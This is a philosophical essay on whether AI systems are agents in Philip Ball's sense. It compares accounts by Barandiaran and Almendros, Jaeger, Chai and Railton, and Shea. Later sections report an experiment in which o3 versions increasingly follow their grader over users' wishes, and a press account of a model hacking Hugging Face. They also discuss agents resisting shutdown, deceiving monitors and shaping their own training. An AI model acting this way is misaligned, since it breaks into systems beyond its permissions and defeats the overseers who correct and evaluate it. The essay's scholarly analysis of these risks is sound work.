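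Self-maintenance is a better way to distinguish organisms from machines. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes the growth of AIs through reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a stronger objection than others to the view that machines merely simulate agency. The paper replies that training only changes patterns of information in existing hardware that has no metabolism, whereas an embryo builds itself. An organism's drive to survive is part of what keeps it in existence. The paper calls any self-preservation by an AI system "a *calculation about survival*".

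Machines clearly differ from organisms physically. A language model's parameters sit in a file and stay the same whether or not anyone uses the model, and the company that runs it pays for the electricity and replaces the broken chips. Even a robot that looks for a socket when its battery runs low doesn't maintain itself as a cell does, because the robot will still exist if it doesn't find one. The paper then concludes that an organism's agency is real and a machine's is simulated, but this needs a further argument. The paper has shown that an organism's drive and a machine's have different origins, and a drive can be real whatever its origin.

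*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also begins from the fact that an AI system doesn't produce its own components. It adds that evolution favours organisms that can survive and reproduce on their own, while people keep the AI systems that are useful to them. It concludes that current systems have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, and can at best form goals that serve the one a user has given them.

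This helps to explain why a capable machine need not want to survive. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, the engineer Eric Drexler similarly argues that people expect advanced AI to pursue its own goals and preserve itself because the only intelligent things they have known are organisms. Still, selection for usefulness doesn't always produce a mere instrument. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to be useful, but a sheepdog circling a flock is trying to keep the sheep together as surely as the hare is trying to escape. The dog's ancestors were agents before anyone bred them, so the example shows that serving someone else's purpose doesn't take agency away, but not that selection for usefulness would create agency in a machine that had none.

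Ball doesn't settle what sets an organism's standard of success, and how far self-maintenance supports his argument depends on the answer. If the need to stay in existence sets the standard, then a language model has no such standard and Ball's contrast between organisms and machines holds. If a history of selection sets it, the contrast is weaker, because training is also a history that explains why a system responds as it does. Ball would then have to explain why selection by a training score doesn't count.

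The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) takes a position between Ball's and the objector's in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his *Mind & Language* paper. He says that AI agents and organisms, unlike rocks and glaciers, both have purposes, but of fundamentally different kinds. Organisms have purposes of their own, while those of current AI agents are imposed from outside, even when the agents start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Shea insists that this isn't a prejudice in favour of living matter. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and that there are already "tiny hints" of it.

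Shea's position seems easier to defend than the claim that robots have only pseudo-agency. Self-maintenance gives Ball good grounds for saying that an organism has something at stake in its goals and that current machines have nothing comparable, but it doesn't show that a trained system has no goals at all. Many human goals, such as finishing a crossword, have little to do with staying alive, and Ball himself expects people to do things that harm their own prospects. So a goal doesn't have to serve self-maintenance to be real. Ball can still say that only a self-maintaining creature could have come to care about crosswords, but he would need to argue for that.

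### Whether there could be artificial agents

Ball has never said that machines are incapable of agency. In his 2020 Aeon essay, he thought a theory of agency could be useful beyond biology. Stephen Downes (2022), in *Life with purpose*, quotes him as saying such a theory might help us interpret "some of our 'smart' machines and technologies". In his 2023 review, Ball says it remains to be seen whether anyone can design true agency into AI.

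Ball also suggests that purely artificial objects might develop agency if enough of them interact in a sufficiently complex way. He calls cells "a kind of existence proof" of this, because they are agents that arise from the interactions of molecules that are not. The example proves that parts without agency can make up a whole that has it, but not that any kind of part will do or that adding more of them is enough. Ball makes a similar point about consciousness in Prospect, where he sees no obvious reason to expect it to appear in a machine just because the machine is big.

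Unlike chatbots, the artificial agents Ball has in mind in the review are materials that repair themselves, draw energy from their surroundings and organise their own structure. He expects the first ones with agency to be partly biological. They might, for instance, contain DNA with instructions for assembling the material, and molecular machinery from cells to read it. This fits his view that agency begins with self-maintenance. An engineer who accepted that view and was trying to build an agent would do better to start with something like an artificial cell than with a larger language model.

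In his July 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, Ball contrasts computers "programmed with our own goals" with genuine artificial agents, which could formulate their own. He suggests that a proper theory of agency might show what it would take to make such agents, and what benefits and dangers they would bring. He also says that no such theory exists yet, so he can't give engineers a specification for an artificial agent or a test for whether someone has already built one.

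In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the summary of a talk that appears to date from June 2026, Ball also warns that if we keep treating the human mind as the standard for all others, we risk anthropomorphizing AI and devaluing human thought as "a machine-like, algorithmic process". We might hear a chatbot talk about its plans and assume that it has plans as a person would. We might also assume that people are only running a program too, and so have nothing that a machine lacks. Ball gave his reasons for rejecting this second idea earlier, in the Prospect article, where he pointed out that a person's decisions can depend on their mood or on how recently they ate.

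## Are today's AI agents agents in Ball's sense, and does the risk depend on it?

Ball doesn't appear to have applied his account of agency to AI agents, the industry's name for language models set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. When he reported in Prospect in 2023 that most people thought language models had no goals of their own, developers had only just begun to build such agents. His July 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine doesn't mention language models. The rest of this section applies his criteria to AI agents, and he might not accept the results.

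Xabier Barandiaran, who helped write the three criteria Ball adopted, has applied them to ChatGPT. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), he and Almendros conclude that language models fail the criteria of individuality and normativity and partly fail that of interactional asymmetry.

### A language model on a long task

Running a trained language model doesn't change it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers turn the model into an agent by letting it save summaries of its earlier work, which serve as its notes. They also have it write a plan and check its own output, connect it to tools, and sometimes have several copies work together.

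Suppose a company asks such an agent to find out why its website is losing orders. The agent works for a day, reading the code, running tests and keeping notes. It tries a repair, and when that fails, it tries another.

To have individuality, an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, as a bacterium does with its membrane. In an AI system, it is hard to say what the agent is. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that none of these produces or sustains itself. On a long task, the notes are another candidate, since the system writes them and they shape what it does next. But the company could give the notes to a different model and carry on, or run the same model on a thousand other jobs at once, and nothing in the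 system determines whether that makes one agent or a thousand.

The agent does much better on interactional asymmetry, which requires it to be a source of activity. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a chatbot as reactive, because a prompt sets it off and it rolls downhill to its next output. They accept that a model that reads its own output can partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" as it rolls. In the website example, nearly everything the agent reads after the first request results from something it did, such as running a test or opening a file. Like the swimming bacterium, which changes what it will sense next by moving, the agent is steering, which Ball says agency involves.

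Barandiaran and Almendros say an AI agent only partly meets this condition, partly because it has no norms of its own. That seems to count its lack of norms twice. A better reason is that the agent does nothing until someone sends it a request, while the molecules in a cell are always active.

The agent clearly fails on normativity, because it doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Nothing happens to it if the website goes on losing orders. Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "purpose-structured" because they learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded" because later training keeps their output within limits that people find acceptable, but neither property gives the models a purpose.

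As further evidence, they say ChatGPT doesn't realise it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This evidence is weak now, and they also describe reasoning models whose developers have built in planning and self-checking. An agent that tries another repair after a test fails is regulating its activity by a standard of success. But the company sets that standard, and failing to meet it doesn't harm the agent. So the case against counting it as an agent in Ball's sense rests on its having nothing at stake, and would hold even if it caught all its errors.

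Barandiaran and Almendros argue that some norms come from habits rather than metabolism. Acting on a habit strengthens it, so in their view a person's habits form a network that keeps itself going and has norms beyond survival. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher struggles to get his sentences right. Their account would help Ball explain how a creature that began by keeping itself alive could come to care about a crossword. On their account, something with no metabolism might also qualify as an agent if its patterns of behaviour sustained themselves. Like Ball, Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a digital agent is possible.

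### Jaeger's denial and the Michigan scale

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Johannes Jaeger denies that any algorithm could be an agent, however large it grows. His starting point is close to Ball's. He thinks every organism from bacteria upwards pursues its own goals, that saying so is not unscientific, and that an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He rejects the objection that nobody programs a trained model's goals. He replies that developers still set the objective, even if it is as general as completing phrases in some language, but now do it so indirectly that people overlook it. He considers "AI agent" a misnomer and would rename the whole field "algorithmic mimicry".

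Jaeger goes further than Ball by arguing that organisms and algorithms differ in three ways that more computing power can't remove. Organisms manufacture their own parts. Their "software" can't be separated from their bodies, whereas engineers deliberately keep a computer's programs independent of its hardware. And organisms live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and the problem itself is often unclear, while algorithms operate in a small world of explicit data and well-defined problems. He infers that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn in limited ways, but can't use common sense, cope with ambiguity, set their own goals or find new ways to represent what they know.

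The first two differences concern how machines are built, and they still hold. The third includes a prediction about what machines can do, and that prediction has held up poorly. The website agent starts from a vague complaint and has to work out what is wrong, and companies already use agents for this kind of work. Such agents also cast doubt on Ball's remark that only living things seem capable of open-ended, improvisational behaviour. Jaeger's argument is stronger if it is only about whose goals a machine serves.

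Jaeger predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Ball similarly expects the first artificial agents to be partly biological.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

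- representing the environment, oneself and the available actions
- having or acquiring goals and directing resources towards them
- estimating the value of each available action
- choosing an action and starting it
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring progress
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this more or less without outside control

Each capacity comes in degrees, so an agent has a profile rather than a single score. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has these capacities only to a low degree, and so does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a spot on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. On Ball's account, the larva is an agent but the vacuum cleaner has only pseudo-agency.

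Chai and Railton agree with Ball that people mostly set the end goals of current AI systems, and that the systems fill in the sub-goals and plans. Ball thinks this disqualifies the machine as an agent, while Chai and Railton see it as a limit on how much agency the machine has, which engineers could relax. Their criteria for agency don't require an agent to maintain itself or to have anything to lose.

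The website agent would score well on planning, choosing and monitoring, so by the Michigan list it is an agent, and a more capable one than the vacuum cleaner. The list can also separate a hare from a bacterium, which Ball's three criteria can't do, but it does so by leaving out what Ball thinks is special about life. Ball's account therefore doesn't count the website agent as an agent, although the two accounts don't differ about what it does.

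### Goals that nobody intended

Ball describes today's computers in Quanta Magazine as "programmed with our own goals", but a recent experiment makes that description hard to accept.

In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores what the model does. The grader is supposed to reward what the developers and users want. As long as it does, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour whether the model is trying to help users or to score well. Okasha describes the same difficulty with organisms, whose behaviour fits many possible goals.

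*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish between the possibilities. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. For example, a model might learn that users like thorough answers but the grader rewards short ones. If its answers then get shorter, it is following the grader. The later the version came in training, the more it followed the grader.

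The run had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how models behave after release. But it is the kind of evidence that DiFrisco and Gawne demanded from biologists, because the researchers changed what the model believed about its possible ends and saw its behaviour change.

The developers used the grader to get a useful model. A model that serves the grader instead has a goal that came from its developers but that they never wanted it to have. The experiment is therefore no problem for Ball if by calling a machine's goals imposed he means, as Shea does, that they came from outside the machine, but he is wrong if he means that its designers chose them.

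The experiment gives no sign of self-maintenance. A version of o3 that ignored its grader would still exist as a file on OpenAI's computers. Nor does the experiment show meaning in the full sense Ball has in mind for organisms. The grader's criteria determine which information the model uses, just as the goal of Maxwell's demon determines whether a molecule's speed matters. But a nutrient matters to a bacterium because the cell will die without food. A low score does the model no comparable harm, and affects it only because the developers use the score to adjust it.

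A model could come closer to self-maintenance by influencing its own training, in which its outputs help determine how its parameters change. A model that chose its outputs to keep its present tendencies would be preserving a pattern of behaviour, a little as Barandiaran and Almendros say habits do.

Even a model that did this consistently would preserve only its tendencies. People would still supply its electricity and decide whether to keep training it. Bad tendencies would be a problem whether or not the model's goals were its own.

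### Which risks need a real agent

Most arguments about the dangers of AI agents depend on whether a system reliably acts as if it were pursuing some end, which is a separate question from whether it has goals of its own. Dennett's intentional stance also requires us to answer only the question about behavior.

In July 2026 the press reported that a "rogue" OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Salvaggio (2026) reports the view of Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that the models did it as part of a "general strategy" to understand how they would be graded. Hugging Face would have needed the same defences whether the models had that goal or only behaved as if they did.

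An imposed end can be enough to produce behaviour that looks like self-interest. Fourie (2025) treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from design, training and deployment. Fourie explains their instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves, by Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is that certain things are necessary if a given end is to be reached. An agent whose job is to keep a website running can't do it after someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if its own existence is of no value to it. Chai and Railton include such self-protective plans among the risks of AI agents, along with deceiving monitors and quietly diverting resources.

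Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that a system becomes more of an agent as it gets better at keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour directed at a single purpose, and that writers on AI agency have largely overlooked this. An agent that can't reliably keep track of its aim can still delete the wrong database, but it is unlikely to carry out a long deception.

Chai and Railton also observe that a language model can't act on the world without tools, and that much worse harm becomes possible once it can trade, fly a drone or control a power grid. This supports Hossaini's argument that agency is a nearer threat than intelligence, if "agency" means the ability to act with little supervision. The threat would still be some way off if the word were used in Ball's sense.

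Jaeger concludes from his argument that people should discuss the dangers of current, narrow AI and stop worrying about artificial agents. The first half is good advice, but the models that broke into Hugging Face were current AI, and they didn't need to be agents in his sense to do it. The headline of an undated column by Ball in The New World calls apocalyptic AI fantasies a "stupid, annoying distraction" from AI's real problems, though the wording may be an editor's. If Ball agrees with it, he needs other grounds, because we can infer little from his account of agency about how much damage a machine without goals of its own could do.

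An AI with goals of its own would add a different danger. Barandiaran and Almendros note that a system able to create its own norms could adopt ours but would also be "open to revolt", and they suggest that the lack of this ability in language models may be an intended safety feature. Developers who find that a model is optimizing for its grader can try to improve the grader, but that would help less with a machine that kept generating new goals. Ball mentions in Quanta Magazine that truly agential machines might bring dangers as well as benefits, but he doesn't say what they are.

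Machines with no goals of their own also pose a danger, because they have no reason to refuse an order. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that automating work with language models removes people, who can disobey and resist, from the sources of power. Chai and Railton doubt that giving users complete control of capable agents would make the world safer, since some users are malicious.

### Responsibility and moral status

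We can usually hold people responsible for what an AI agent does without a theory of its goals. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's computers and the company sues the agent's developer. A court can decide whether the attack was foreseeable and the safeguards were adequate without deciding whether the agent was trying to do anything.

Talk of a machine's intentions can draw attention away from the people who built it. Salvaggio complains that the industry interprets nearly everything models do in terms of intentions, and he cites Coxon's account of the break-in as one example. He is right that such language can mislead policymakers. But it can also describe patterns in what models do that investigators might otherwise miss, and describing a model's strategy doesn't prevent them from blaming the company.

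Chai and Railton would go further and hold the AI agents themselves accountable, much as corporations are. A corporation has no unified mind or moral feelings, yet courts can fine it or break it up. The comparison works for rules that an agent can follow or break, but less well for penalties. A fine changes what a corporation does because its owners and managers stand to lose money. Nobody inside the website agent stands to lose anything. The threat of being switched off would deter it only if it already acted to avoid being switched off, and developers have good reason to prevent that tendency.

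Moral status depends much more on whether a system has goals of its own. An agent can write that it doesn't want to be switched off without having that preference. If nothing can go well or badly for the agent, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong it. Shea says the difference between imposed purposes and a system's own purposes matters for AI welfare. Normativity, the criterion that language models most clearly fail, is about whether anything is at stake for the system.

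Having its own goals wouldn't be enough to make an AI agent matter morally. On Ball's account a bacterium has its own goals, and few people think that taking an antibiotic wrongs the bacteria it kills. Many people would say that a being matters morally if it has experiences, and Ball holds that agency doesn't require them. He does think that a mind must have experiences, so he would probably disagree with Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), which makes the answer depend on whether the agents have their own goals.

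Shea thinks people can choose whether to give AI systems purposes of their own or to build increasingly powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purpose. Building only tools would avoid creating machines that might rebel because of goals they had formed themselves, or that we might wrong by frustrating those goals. But it would not stop a tool from pursuing its grader's approval in ways that harm its users.
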